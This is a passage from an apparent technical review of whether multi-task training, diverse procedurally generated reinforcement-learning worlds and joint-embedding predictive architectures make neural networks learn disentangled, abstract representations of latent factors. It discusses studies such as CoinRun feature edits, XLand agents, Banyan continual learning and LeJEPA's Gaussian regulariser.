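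The researchers also examined how the RNN stores its estimate by looking for states that barely change when input stops. They found a continuous two-dimensional sheet of these states, with a place for each combination of factor values. A network trained without noise did not form this sheet. Adding more noise in training improved the probes' performance on unseen regions, even though all the tests used the same noise level. Three tasks with heavy noise worked about as well as twelve with less, although the extra noise reduced accuracy on the training tasks to just over 90%.

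Several departures from the theory did little harm. Median r² was still 0.95 when the noise was correlated over time or had a skewed distribution. Probes also did well on unseen regions when the factors were correlated in training, up to a correlation of 0.97. They did much worse when the factors were perfectly correlated and so never varied separately.

### Earlier evidence

Researchers had seen signs of the effect before the theorem. Maziarka, Nowak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Relationship Between Disentanglement and Multi-Task Learning*, used three sets of images with known factors and invented ten tasks for each. Each task was to predict the output of a random neural network applied to the true factors. A shared encoder produced the representation, and each task had its own small network, or head, that made predictions from it. On four measures of disentanglement, including DCI,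 this representation nearly always scored higher than those of untrained encoders and encoders trained on one task. A network with a single head for all ten tasks scored lower than one with separate heads, but higher than the single-task networks.

All four measures give higher scores to axis-aligned representations, so this result goes beyond what the theorem predicts. Part of the gain may come from the many-task encoders keeping more information. A decoder could reconstruct sharp images from the many-task representation but only blurry ones from a single-task representation. An encoder that discards a factor cannot score well on that factor.

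Maziarka and colleagues also tested whether disentangled representations help with many tasks, and got mixed results. They froze representations from three kinds of autoencoder and trained new heads on them. A plain autoencoder, which is not trained to disentangle, gave the lowest errors of the three on two of the image sets. Using the true factors as the representation gave even lower errors on those two sets, but the highest error of all on the third, 150 compared with 63 for a VAE.

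Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, came closer to the later theorem. Their scenes had five factors. An input network designed to tangle these factors produced a representation with about 200 dimensions, in which about 4% of units were active for any one scene. A second network learned to classify scenes by random flat boundaries in factor space. Johnston and Fusi tested its representation by fitting linear readouts on one half of factor space and applying them to the other half. Readouts that sorted scenes into two new categories exceeded 90% accuracy once the network had trained on eight tasks. Readouts that estimated a factor's value exceeded an r² of 0.8 after nine tasks.

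These networks received no noise, so abstract representations can emerge without it, even though the later theorem requires it. Johnston and Fusi instead explain the result by arguing that training strengthens the part of the network's activity that matches the correct answers. The correct answers to P random linear tasks vary in roughly min(P, D) main dimensions, however many dimensions the input has. With one task, the activity collapses almost to a line, and with ten it spreads over all five factors. This explains why networks tend toward a linear code but doesn't guarantee one.

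### Do the labels already contain the answer?

Both the theorem and the main experiment of Johnston and Fusi use tasks that are linear in the factors, so the labels contain information about which coordinates are right. This is why the theorem is compatible with the impossibility results for unlabelled data. If the noise and the boundaries had been simple in a swirled version of size and colour, the same proof would have recovered that version. The network finds coordinates in which its tasks are simple, and these match the coordinates people would choose only if the tasks are simple in those too.

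Johnston and Fusi also trained networks on grid tasks, which divide factor space into a grid and assign each cell at random to one of two categories. Networks trained only on these tasks did not recover the factors, and finer grids made the representation less abstract. But when 15 linear tasks were combined with more than 45 grid tasks, the representation remained strongly abstract. Their explanation is that linear tasks share a structure, so one set of directions helps with all of them. The answers to different grid tasks are almost unrelated, so the network handles each with a small additional component.

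Some boundaries that curve in factor space interfere less with disentanglement. Vafidis and colleagues trained RNNs on a mixture of linear tasks and tasks that asked whether the product of the two factors exceeded a threshold, such as weighing the size of a reward against its probability. Probes still reached a median r² of 0.94 on unseen regions. So not every task has to be linear in the factors, but these results still depend on a substantial share of linear tasks.

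*Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations* (2026) found that the structure of the tasks also affects how closely a network's representations match human judgements of meaning. The match was worse when the researchers removed the tasks' disentangled structure but kept the same level of visual abstraction. Networks that had to infer the current task as they went usually matched people better than networks trained on the same tasks with a fixed linear head for each one. The study measured similarity to people rather than disentanglement, but its results suggest that the number of tasks is not the only thing that matters.

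### Which axes does the network recover?

Tasks that are linear in the true factors x* may still not identify those factors. Suppose R is a rotation and u = Rx* gives the rotated factors. Any question about c · x* is also a question about (Rc) · u. If the vectors c point in random directions, the vectors Rc do too, and the tasks can't distinguish size and colour from the two variables at 45 degrees to them. If a representation's directions for size and colour are orthogonal and equal in length, its directions for the rotated pair are also orthogonal.

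Linear readability is even less specific, because a code that is linear in size and colour is also linear in the pair "size + colour" and "colour". The directions for size and colour are orthogonal only because of how the task boundaries are spread. If most real tasks depended on the sum of size and colour and few on the difference between them, the directions for other pairs of variables could be closer to orthogonal than those for size and colour.

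Vafidis and colleagues reply that a network does not need to identify the axes, because a linear readout works even when they are not identified. This is a good reply if the aim is to learn new linear tasks, but it is less satisfactory if someone wants to find the factors without already knowing them, because the representation looks the same whichever pair of factors is real.

A further restriction can identify the axes. One option is to make each task's head use only a few units. Gutheil, Hitzginger and Legenstein (2026), in *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning*, instead restrict the representation itself. Their factors take categories as values, such as square or heart, rather than quantities. The units are divided into groups, and only the unit with the strongest input in each group is active. They prove that if such a network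 gives the correct probabilities for enough varied linear tasks, each group represents exactly one factor and each unit one category. Only the order of the groups and units remains arbitrary. The proof assumes one group per factor, the same number of categories for every factor, and one unit per category in each group.

A small example shows why mixtures fail. Suppose one group encodes whether an object is small or large, and the other encodes whether its size and colour "match", meaning small and red or large and blue. Together, the groups identify all four objects. But a readout has to combine them to recover colour, because "match" means red for a small object and blue for a large one. No weighted sum can do this, so the network would fail at linear tasks that involve colour. The network can't use a rotation either, because that would replace the ones and zeros with intermediate values.

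In experiments, the main difficulty was finding the solution. With five factors of five categories each and 30 tasks, three of five training runs solved the tasks perfectly, and all three recovered the factors. The theorem requires at least as many tasks as total categories, which here is 25. Two of five runs succeeded with 25 tasks and three of five with 20, but no run reached optimal performance with fewer than 20. In four of five runs with larger groups, where several units could share a category, the network solved the tasks and recovered every factor. In the fifth, it used the spare units to mix information about two factors.

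Gutheil and colleagues then used images of coloured shapes at different positions. Three of five runs recovered all 29 categories, and the other two recovered 26 and 28. For these runs they added a penalty that favours readouts with few connections, because preliminary runs without it gave weaker results.

The representation was also useful for new tasks. In the experiment with larger groups, the researchers used it to train a classifier on a new task, then tested the classifier on a pair of categories it had never seen together. With 100 training examples, the classifier scored 0.987 on AUC, a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. A classifier trained directly on the tangled input scored 0.917 with 4,400 examples. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the groups, because the tangled input involved no many-task training. An ordinary many-task network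 with the same training would be a better comparison.

### Do real tasks cover all the factors?

The theorem's condition concerns the directions of the boundaries as well as their number. A network trained on a thousand tasks that depend only on size can discard colour. Vafidis and colleagues see this as a link between what an agent does and what it represents, with richer tasks revealing finer factors. They also accept that some problems do not divide into separate factors, and that a coarser representation is sometimes more suitable.

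Johnston and Fusi trained networks on tasks that each applied to only part of factor space, as a rule for judging ripeness might apply to only one kind of fruit. These networks needed 14 tasks, instead of eight or nine, to reach the same thresholds. This suggests that training can produce a common representation from tasks that each cover part of the space, provided that together they cover all of it.

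The condition is hard to check outside artificial worlds because nobody knows how many factors natural tasks involve or what shape their boundaries take. Vafidis and colleagues suggest that predicting words or missing parts of images may work like many tasks about one hidden scene, but the theorem does not cover those prediction tasks.

### A shared code without shared parts

The theorem also does not guarantee a unified factored representation (UFR). If 24 separate networks each gave the correct probability for one boundary, their combined outputs would satisfy the theorem, but each network would have to unscramble the input separately. Something else must make the tasks share a representation, such as a hidden layer too small to hold 24 separate solutions.

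Networks that perform one task at a time, with an extra input (a cue) identifying the task, provide clearer evidence of shared mechanisms. Yang, Joglekar and colleagues (2019), in *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks*, trained an RNN on 20 tasks in this way. Groups of units specialised in processes that several tasks needed, and the network could sometimes perform one task when given a combination of the cues for other tasks.

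*Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024) found that recurrent networks trained on many tasks reuse dynamical motifs across tasks. These are patterns of change in the network's activity that carry out a particular computation. For example, several tasks require remembering an angle, and the network used the same ring of stable states for all of them. In networks whose units could not take negative values, clusters of units implemented the motifs, and disabling a cluster impaired the tasks that relied on it. This is good evidence of reusable parts because the researchers intervened in the computation.

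Cued networks can still lack a common code for the factors. Vafidis and colleagues trained an RNN on two cued tasks that used the same two streams of evidence. The first task was to report which stream was stronger, and the second was to report whether their sum exceeded zero. The network formed a separate line of stable states for each task, one apparently tracking the difference between the streams and the other their sum. Each state held only what the current task needed, so the researchers could not recover both factors from it. They tested only two tasks, and they note that cued networks can be efficient when one task contains part of another.

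The cue seems to matter more than whether the network receives all its labels together. Johnston and Fusi also trained networks without a cue on examples that each carried the label for just one task, and abstract representations emerged with 11 to 14 tasks. A network has to keep all the factors unless it is cued to the task in advance and can discard those the task does not need.

Park's experiment with cities tests whether tasks that share a code also share what the network learns later. After training a network on all seven tasks, Park added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic Ocean and trained the network further on examples that included them. If the network had a single map that served every task, learning a city's position through one task should have made that position available to the others. New examples about angles produced considerable transfer to the other tasks, but new examples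 about distances produced none.

Combining tasks did not reliably help. When Park taught the new cities through two tasks at once, pairs that included distance often did worse than the better of the two tasks alone. With those pairs, linear probes fitted to the old cities misplaced the new ones by nearly ten times as much as with pairs that left distance out. A network trained on the same cities from the start placed them as accurately as any others, so their position in the ocean did not cause the errors. Park suggests that training on distances stored the new cities in parts of the network's activity that the other tasks did not use. The experiments do not identify the mechanism, and they cover one architecture at a small scale. But they show that a network can answer all seven kinds of question from what looks like one map and still fail to update that map as a whole when it learns new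 cities.

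## Does diversity in procedurally generated worlds organise what agents learn?

The networks in the many-task experiments learned from labels that contained information about the latent factors. A reinforcement learning agent gets much less guidance. It receives an observation, such as an image from a game, chooses an action and sometimes receives a reward. Training adjusts the agent's weights to make actions that led to more reward more likely. The agent's rule for choosing actions is called its policy. Many agents also learn a value function, which predicts how much reward is still to come.

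If a game has only a few levels, an agent can memorise them. Procedural generation makes this harder because a program builds each level from random numbers, putting walls, enemies and prizes in new arrangements. A detector that recognises an enemy anywhere should be more useful than a memory of particular scenes. Designers vary the levels to improve performance on new ones, so any disentanglement that results is a side effect.

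### XLand and AdA

DeepMind built two of the largest task spaces of this kind. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan et al., 2021) trained agents in XLand, a set of simulated 3D worlds where players move around, carry objects and pursue goals. Each goal combines simple relations, such as "hold a purple sphere" or "see the opponent", using "and", "or" and "not". Worlds of nine by nine tiles have more than 10¹⁶ possible layouts, and about 200 relations give more than 10³⁷ possible two-player games. The training program kept replacing tasks that had become too easy or were still too hard. Other environment generators, such as POET and OMNI, also adapt tasks to the agent's abilities.

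The final agent earned some reward on every test task that a person could solve, without further training. It could play hide and seek and capture the flag, neither of which had appeared in training. In one world without ramps, it threw objects until a slab landed against a ledge, froze the slab in place and walked up it. On a range of hand-made tasks, it averaged 39% of the maximum conceivable reward, and 30 minutes of extra training raised this to 77%. A new agent given the same 30 minutes reached 9%. But the final agent failed at tasks that required building several ramps.

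*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes AdA, an agent trained in an expanded XLand with more than 10⁴⁰ tasks. Each task has its own rules about what happens when objects meet, so a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube. The agent cannot always see the rules, so it has to experiment. Its weights stay fixed, but it remembers earlier attempts at the same task and uses them to improve. On new tasks it adapted within minutes, about as fast as trained human players.

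These abilities do not show how the agents store what they have learned. To examine the XLand agent's internal activity, Stooke and colleagues recorded three of its modules over 30,000 episodes and fitted a Kohonen network to each, a map that places similar patterns of activity close together on a disc. They tested whether a pattern's position on the map predicted simple facts about the game. They counted a fact as represented if the accuracy was at least 80%, where guessing gives 50%.

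By this standard, the agent represented whether it was holding an object and whether it was currently earning reward, even though reward was not one of its inputs. It kept track of only those relations in its goal that belonged to the option it was pursuing. This fits evidence from many-task training that networks can discard factors the current task does not need.

The test shows that some facts can be decoded from clusters of activity, but not whether a linear probe could decode them or whether they lie along separate directions. The designers also gave the network a module for processing goals and a component that predicts individual relations, so some of the organisation may come from the architecture. Measuring what the variety of tasks contributed would require comparing this agent with one trained on fewer tasks.

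### CoinRun and the diversity hypothesis

Researchers made that kind of comparison in 2020 with a much smaller agent that played the video game CoinRun. The player runs and jumps past buzzsaws, enemies and chasms to reach a coin at the end of each level. The coin is the only reward, so the value function is roughly the predicted chance of finishing the level. After about two billion steps of training on newly generated levels, the agent failed about one level in 200.

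The network had five convolutional layers, each of which applied the same small detectors at every position in the image. Each detector's output is called a channel. The researchers concentrated on the third layer, which had 32 channels, because they found the other layers much harder to interpret.

They first estimated how much each unit in the layer raised or lowered the predicted chance of success by increasing the layer's activity gradually from zero to its actual values and adding up each unit's contribution along the way. They then compressed these contributions into a few directions, each a weighted combination of channels, and labelled each direction by looking at the image patches that activated it most. Some directions responded to coins, others to buzzsaws or to enemies moving left.

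Most directions almost coincided with a single channel, so the layer was close to axis-aligned for types of object. However, the compression method allows only non-negative weights, which may favour such directions. The separation was incomplete. The direction for coins also responded to a white square in the top left corner of the screen that indicates the player is running right at full speed. Coins never appear in that part of the screen, so the network could use one direction for both without confusing them.

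A direction that makes sense to a person may still have no effect on what the agent does. The researchers therefore changed the weights leading out of the layer so that later layers no longer received any signal along the chosen direction. They tested each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused it to fail:

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or several causes |
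|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Without the buzzsaw direction | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Without the left-moving enemy direction | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

Each edit mainly damaged the intended ability. The second edit also increased collisions with enemies moving right, perhaps because enemies can turn around. This is good evidence that the network used the directions and that they were largely separate.

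The edits only partly blinded the agent to these objects. It failed because of buzzsaws on 12.76% of levels after the edit, compared with 32.20% when the researchers made buzzsaws invisible to the original agent. Even with further editing, they could reproduce at most about half the effect of invisibility without harming the agent's other abilities. The network must therefore have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws. If those were separate mechanisms for the same job, the network was partly fractured in Kumar and colleagues' sense, even though one of its layers had fairly clean features.

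The researchers could find interpretable features only in agents trained on many game levels, and only for objects, which are what CoinRun's generator rearranges. They therefore proposed the diversity hypothesis, which says that a network will usually develop interpretable features at a given level of abstraction, such as that of objects, if and only if its training data vary enough at that level. The argument for "only if" is that, without enough diversity, memorised details work as well as general features, and a person looking at them finds no consistent meaning. The "if" part is looser, because a feature must also matter for the task.

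CoinRun has only a few visual patterns and simple rules of movement, and its generator varies neither. As the hypothesis predicts, the early layers seemed to detect memorised arrangements of colours, and the late layers contained mixtures that the researchers could not decipher.

To test the hypothesis, they trained agents on fixed sets of between 100 and 100,000 levels, with two agents for each number. Two researchers then judged eight features from each agent, without being told how many levels it had trained on. They checked whether a feature consistently focused on the same objects and whether its effect on the value function made sense. Averaging over both agents and both judges gives these results:

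| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

All the agents completed more than 99% of their training levels, so training performance did not distinguish good features from bad ones. The agents trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorised how long each level takes. Their predicted chance of success rose smoothly as they played, and their features focused on irrelevant objects in the background.

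The ratings are less reliable than the completion rates. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one judge rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The judges could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on from the smoothness of the value graphs, and they stopped collecting ratings once the trend seemed clear. The researchers called the results illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

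They think that diversity produces interpretable features by making the agent generalise. The experiment cannot establish this, because generalisation and interpretability both rose with the number of levels. An interpretable feature is also not necessarily part of a disentangled representation. The judges assessed features one at a time, which does not test whether a linear probe works on unseen combinations of factors.

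Another experiment by the same researchers suggests that not all diversity helps. They gave CoinRun's characters and objects randomly generated appearances, but this did not improve a method that visualises features by constructing images to activate them. An agent can play the game by recognising a few small patterns of pixels, so it may not have had to learn much to cope with the extra visual variety. Diversity may help only when the agent has to handle it to succeed.

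### More levels are not always more diverse

Later work on similar agents gives the hypothesis only partial support. Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, studied four procedurally generated games, including CoinRun. They grouped game states by the agent's internal activity and asked 15 people to judge clips from three of the games. On a five-point scale, the participants' average agreement that the groups were meaningful was mostly above 4. But the researchers had added a module whose losses tighten the groups, and an ordinary agent's features formed no clear clusters when plotted. The result is therefore weak evidence about what diverse levels produce by themselves.

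An agent trained on the game Heist is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. In Heist, the player collects up to three keys, always in the order blue, green, red, before collecting a gem. The agent trained on an unlimited supply of generated mazes, but it did not develop a separate channel for each target. The same channels were active whichever object it was heading for, but at different levels. Sparse autoencoders did not reveal separate features either.

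The information was still there, since linear probes on one convolutional layer identified the current target with 99% accuracy. It also affected behaviour. In a maze where the agent could go to any key directly, it chose blue first in 93% of trials. Adding the same number to every unit in the last convolutional layer made the agent choose green in 94%.

One possible explanation is that the mazes varied but the order of the keys did not. The agent's progress therefore determined its current target, so the network could store both as one quantity. Vafidis and colleagues found a similar problem with factors that were perfectly correlated in training. If so, the Heist result is compatible with the diversity hypothesis, because the levels were not diverse in the relevant respect. However, the study covers one game and a small network, and most of the results come from a single stage of training.

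A large number of levels can also contain little variety. Costales and Nikolaidis (2024) point out in *Enabling Adaptive Agent Training in Open-Ended Simulators by Targeting Diversity* that random settings of a level generator often produce nearly identical levels. They demonstrate this with a grid where the agent has to find a goal. In one version, the goal's row depends on the sum of 24 numbers, each −1, 0 or 1. There are more than 280 billion settings, but when each number is chosen at random, more than 95% of the resulting levels have the goal in the middle third of its range. The size of XLand's task space is therefore weak evidence that its tasks varied in every respect that matters.

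### Changing the number of colours

Diversity is easier to control in a labelled dataset. In the experiment with coloured shapes described earlier, del Río and colleagues varied the number of colours while keeping the number of images fixed. Accuracy on shapes in unseen combinations was 1% with 8 colours, 2% with 27, 49% with 64, 82% with 125 and 90% with 216. With 216 colours, accuracy was still 81% when they used a quarter of the images, so variety mattered much more than the amount of data.

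Shrinking the network made it generalise even worse with 8 colours, while enlarging it helped slightly with 216. This is evidence against the explanation that many colours help only because the network lacks the capacity to memorise every pairing. If that were the reason, a smaller network should struggle to memorise the pairings even with fewer colours, and so generalise better.

The statistical link between colour and shape in the training images better predicted how well the network did on unseen combinations. The more a colour revealed about an object's shape, the worse the network did (a correlation of −0.79). When this link was similarly strong, datasets with more colours still gave better results.

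More colours raised the disentanglement and completeness scores, D and C, for the vectors used to name shapes but lowered them for those used to name colours. Accuracy on colours in unseen combinations still rose from 51% to 78%, so the lower scores did not mean worse generalisation. Telling 216 colours apart may require patterns spread over many units, which D and C penalise even if the patterns are orderly.

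In both this experiment and CoinRun, varying one factor improved the representation of another. More colours gave cleaner codes for shape, and more level layouts gave cleaner features for objects. This makes sense if diversity works by breaking the link between a factor and its surroundings. But del Río and colleagues trained their network on correct answers rather than rewards, so their scores may not carry over to agents.

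### Three kinds of diversity in one world

Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, brought similar control to reinforcement learning. In their grid world, Banyan, the agent has to make a goal object by combining and transforming other objects in the right order. The agent sees the grid and a description of the goal but not the recipe. The researchers can separately vary three things:

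- the layout, meaning the walls and the starting positions of the objects;
- the objects that a recipe uses;
- the recipe's structure, meaning which steps it has and how they depend on one another.

The effect of combining any two particular objects is the same in every task, so knowledge of these effects is reusable.

The researchers trained agents on one set of tasks, then switched them to another and let them continue learning. They measured the transfer gap, which is the success rate at the start of the new set minus the success rate at the end of the old one. An agent whose success rate falls from 80% to 50% has a gap of −0.3. Increasing any of the three kinds of diversity in the first set brought the gap closer to zero. This held both for an algorithm that learns a policy directly and for PQN, which learns to predict the value of each action.

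Diversity in recipe structure seemed to benefit learning more than the other two kinds. Seth and colleagues suggest this is because an agent can reuse the same order of steps with new layouts or objects, whereas each new structure requires its own order. Structural diversity was also the only kind that improved success on the old tasks after training on the new ones.

They also asked whether diversity helps by producing better representations, and tested this by measuring PQN's prediction errors. At each step, PQN predicts the reward still to come, and its error is the difference between that prediction and the sum of the reward it receives and its next prediction. With more diversity of any kind, the errors were smaller on the first data from the new tasks.

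This evidence about representations is indirect. Smaller errors could also come from a better readout of the same representation, or from new tasks resembling some of the old ones more closely when there are many old ones. A network could transfer well with the rotated code, or even with the curved code if its later layers had learned to decode it. Probes on unseen combinations would help distinguish these possibilities.

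In a longer experiment, the researchers trained agents on ten sets of tasks in turn, each with up to 256 layouts and 256 recipe structures. With 16 of each, the success rate at the end of a set rose from 69% on the first to 94% on the tenth. With 256 of each, the agents started every new set at about the level they had reached on the previous one but then barely improved, finishing the third set at 79% and the tenth at 81%.

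Meanwhile, these agents' success on the first set rose from 77% at the end of the first stage to 93% after the tenth, even though they had not practised it in between. They ended up better at those tasks than at the ones they had just been practising. This makes it unlikely that the network was too small, and larger networks showed the same pattern.

Replacing the recurrent network with a transformer did not help, nor did three methods designed for continual learning. One of these methods gave each set of tasks its own output layer. Separate output layers removed the improvement on old tasks, which suggests that the improvement depends on a shared output layer. The researchers found a similar trade-off in Kinetix, a game with simulated physics.

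Seth and colleagues conclude that the agents kept improving at what the tasks had in common but stopped adapting to what was specific to each new set. Learning might have stayed easy if diversity had given the agents parts they could freely recombine. As in Park's experiment with cities, a network that performed well across many tasks could not necessarily learn something new easily. The experiments do not show whether the obstacle lies in the representation or in the way training changes it.

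### A general agent must contain a world model

Behaviour alone can sometimes prove that an agent has learned certain information. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove this in *General agents contain world models* for agents that can pursue a wide range of goals. They assume an environment with a finite number of states, where the agent can get from any state to any other. The probability that a given action in one state leads to another state stays the same over time. A world model is an approximate table of these probabilities.

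The agent takes a goal and a history of events and chooses an action. A goal can be a sequence of up to n steps, or a choice between several sequences. The agent need not be perfect. For each goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. The theorem states that the policy then determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

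|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof extracts the estimates from the agent's choices. Suppose pressing a button opens a door with an unknown probability. The agent can aim either for the door to open at most k times in 100 presses or for it to open more than k times, and its first action reveals which aim it has chosen. If a competent agent switches from "more than k" to "at most k" when k reaches about 70, the probability must be about 70%.

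For an event with probability 0.5 and an agent that always does as well as possible, the formula gives a maximum error of 0.1 when n is 51 and 0.01 when n is 5,001. Agents that can handle longer goals must therefore encode more accurate models. For an event with probability 0.001, however, the maximum error at n = 51 is about 0.006, six times the probability, so such an agent need not have learned much about rare events. A second theorem shows that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not have learned any of the probabilities.

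In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the researchers recovered accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the agents did well on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that choose partly at random, although this randomness makes the estimates less accurate.

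The theorem does not determine how the agent organises its model. The method uses only the agent's choices, so two agents that always make the same choices yield the same table, even if they work differently inside. One might compute the effect of a button in a single place, while the other has a separate circuit for every room. Even a lookup table with the right action for every history and goal would satisfy the theorem.

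The table also treats each state as a whole. "Red ball on the left" and "red ball on the right" are two different states, and the theorem does not require the agent to represent colour separately from position. Richens and colleagues add that their proof does not show that the agent uses the model to plan. The theorem therefore guarantees that the agent has information about the world, but not that it represents this information abstractly or in reusable parts.

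### How much of the evidence is about internals?

Most of the evidence on generated worlds, including the XLand and AdA results, mainly concerns what agents can do, and Banyan's transfer gaps and prediction errors bear on representation only indirectly. Of these reinforcement learning experiments, only the CoinRun study both varied the number of levels and examined the resulting features, and it relied on two people's ratings of small networks. The colour experiment measured disentanglement more formally, but in a network that learned from labels. Together, these studies make it plausible that the right kind of diversity helps separate some features, but they do not show that generated worlds give agents a disentangled representation of all the factors, or a single reusable mechanism for each function.

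## Do joint-embedding predictive architectures recover the variables behind the data?

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns without labels or rewards by predicting the representation of one view or moment from that of another. If it recovers the latent factors, the information about them must come from how researchers pair the observations and from the terms in the loss other than the prediction term.

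### Training and collapse

*From Alignment to Prediction* (Dutta, Vyas and Roy, 2026) explains that a typical JEPA has three networks. A context encoder represents the visible part of the input, and a target encoder represents the hidden part. A predictor then estimates the target's representation from the context's. The loss is the squared distance between the estimate and the target's representation. I-JEPA, the version for images, hides regions of a photograph, and V-JEPA hides regions of a video in space and time.

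Because the network never has to reconstruct pixels, it can discard unpredictable details, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. But it can also discard everything else, because if the encoders give every input the same representation, prediction is trivial and the loss is zero. Researchers call this complete collapse. In dimensional collapse, the representations still vary, but only along a few directions, so some factors are lost.

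Researchers have several ways to prevent collapse. Many JEPAs use a stop-gradient, so training moves the prediction towards the target but not the reverse. The target encoder's weights are then often a slow-moving average of the context encoder's. Contrastive methods push the representations of unrelated inputs apart. VICReg uses penalties to keep the variance of each unit high and the correlations between units low. In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) compare designing such safeguards to a game of Whac-A-Mole, because the safeguards need careful tuning and a degenerate representation can still satisfy some of them.

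### Prediction leaves the coordinates free

Even without collapse, good predictions do not determine how a JEPA arranges what it stores. Suppose an encoder f and a predictor p make perfect predictions, and let A be any invertible matrix. A second network can multiply every representation by A if its predictor first undoes the multiplication, then predicts as before and multiplies by A again:

new encoder: A f(x)

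new predictor: A p(A⁻¹z)

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Social-JEPA* that the second network also predicts perfectly. If f stores size and colour in the direct code, the second network could store them in the rotated or skewed code. A flexible enough predictor can also undo one-to-one nonlinear changes, so the curved code, which stores the product of size and colour, could also have a loss of zero.

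When predictions are imperfect, the loss is lower for some representations than others, but this difference doesn't help recover the variables behind the data. Halving every value in the representation moves it towards collapse and divides the squared error by four, while rotating the representation leaves the error unchanged.

In practice, separately trained JEPAs are more alike than this argument requires. Zhang and colleagues trained JEPAs on different views of the same scenes and fitted a linear map from one network's representations to the other's. The map was approximately correct on new data, even when the two views shared almost no pixels. The freedom to multiply by A explains why two networks may need such a map, but not why a linear one is enough. The researchers' theoretical model assumes that both networks already encode a shared state linearly. As with other measures of similarity,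 a good match does not establish that either network has an abstract representation.

### LeJEPA and its Gaussian target

Balestriero and LeCun replace the usual safeguards with an explicit requirement: across many inputs, the representations should follow an isotropic Gaussian distribution. Each unit then has a standard normal distribution, the units are independent, and the cloud of representations has the same shape from every direction. Their method, LeJEPA, needs no predictor or stop-gradient. Its loss is

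(1 − λ) × alignment + λ × SIGReg

The alignment term is the squared distance between the representations of different views of the same input. SIGReg (sketched isotropic Gaussian regularization) measures how far the distribution of representations is from the Gaussian target, and λ sets the relative weight of the two terms.

Comparing distributions directly in hundreds of dimensions takes a lot of computation, so SIGReg compares them along one direction at a time. The published code picks 256 random directions at each training step and projects the representations onto each, giving 256 lists of numbers. It compares each list with a standard normal distribution by averaging functions such as cos(tx) over the numbers x, for several values of t. For that distribution, the average of cos x is 0.61. If every representation has collapsed to zero, the average is 1, and the difference adds to the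 penalty. If the representations have collapsed onto a few directions, the comparison detects this in projections onto other directions.

SIGReg's requirement is stricter than VICReg's. Suppose the first unit is standard normal, and the second equals either the first or its negative, with equal probability. The points form an X, but the units are uncorrelated and have the same variance, so VICReg's penalties would not detect a problem. SIGReg can detect it, because the projection onto a diagonal is zero half the time and so isn't Gaussian.

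The Gaussian target prevents collapse and is also meant to help with tasks not known in advance. Balestriero and LeCun prove that, for a fixed total variance, linear probes have the lowest worst-case error when the variance is equal in all directions. They also find that the isotropic Gaussian is the best distribution for two common kinds of nonlinear probe. In one test, a linear classifier on a frozen LeJEPA encoder reached 79% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

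SIGReg was introduced to make linear probes work well on unknown tasks, not to separate latent factors, so its pressure towards separating them is incidental. But that aim is close to the goal of an abstract representation, so it is less surprising that the method favours one.

### Why nonlinear distortion raises the loss

SIGReg alone cannot identify the factors. The swirl described earlier leaves independent normal factors independent and normal, so a swirled representation would satisfy SIGReg perfectly. Klindt and colleagues prove that the alignment term rules out the swirl in a particular kind of world. The proof checker Lean verified their proofs, taking some standard mathematical results as given.

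In this world, N independent factors generate each observation, and each factor z has a standard normal distribution. The matching factor in the second view is

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

where η is fresh standard normal noise. The formula shrinks the factor slightly and adds just enough noise to bring its variance back to 1. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the two views, and it is the same for every factor. An unknown function turns the factors into observations, and the encoder, which has N outputs, must be flexible enough to undo it.

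If the outputs have the required Gaussian distribution, minimising the distance between the two views' representations is the same as maximising the correlation between each output's values in the two views. The task in the proof is therefore to find which functions of the factors have the highest correlation between the two views.

A factor itself has a correlation of ρ. To find the correlation for its square, subtract 1 so that the mean is zero. For a given z, the expected value of z′² − 1 is

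ρ²z² + (1 − ρ²) − 1 = ρ²(z² − 1)

so the correlation is ρ², which is lower than ρ. The product of two different factors also has a correlation of ρ², because each factor contributes one ρ. This counts against the curved code, whose first unit is such a product.

The same pattern holds for more complicated functions. Any output with finite variance splits into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, built from functions called Hermite polynomials. A part of degree d has a correlation of ρᵈ, and parts of different degrees are uncorrelated with each other, even across views. If wᵈ is the share of the output's variance at degree d, then

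correlation = w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …

Suppose ρ = 0.9 and four fifths of an output's variance comes from its linear part and one fifth from a quadratic part. Its correlation is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.882, compared with 0.9 for a purely linear output. It contributes 2 × (1 − 0.882) = 0.236 to the alignment loss, compared with a minimum of 0.2.

Every optimal output must therefore be linear in the true factors. The outputs must also be uncorrelated and have equal variance, so the full representation can only be a rotation of those factors, possibly with a reflection. It counts as disentangled because it is abstract and its directions for different factors are orthogonal. But it need not be axis-aligned, and identifying the individual factors requires further structure in the world or the loss.

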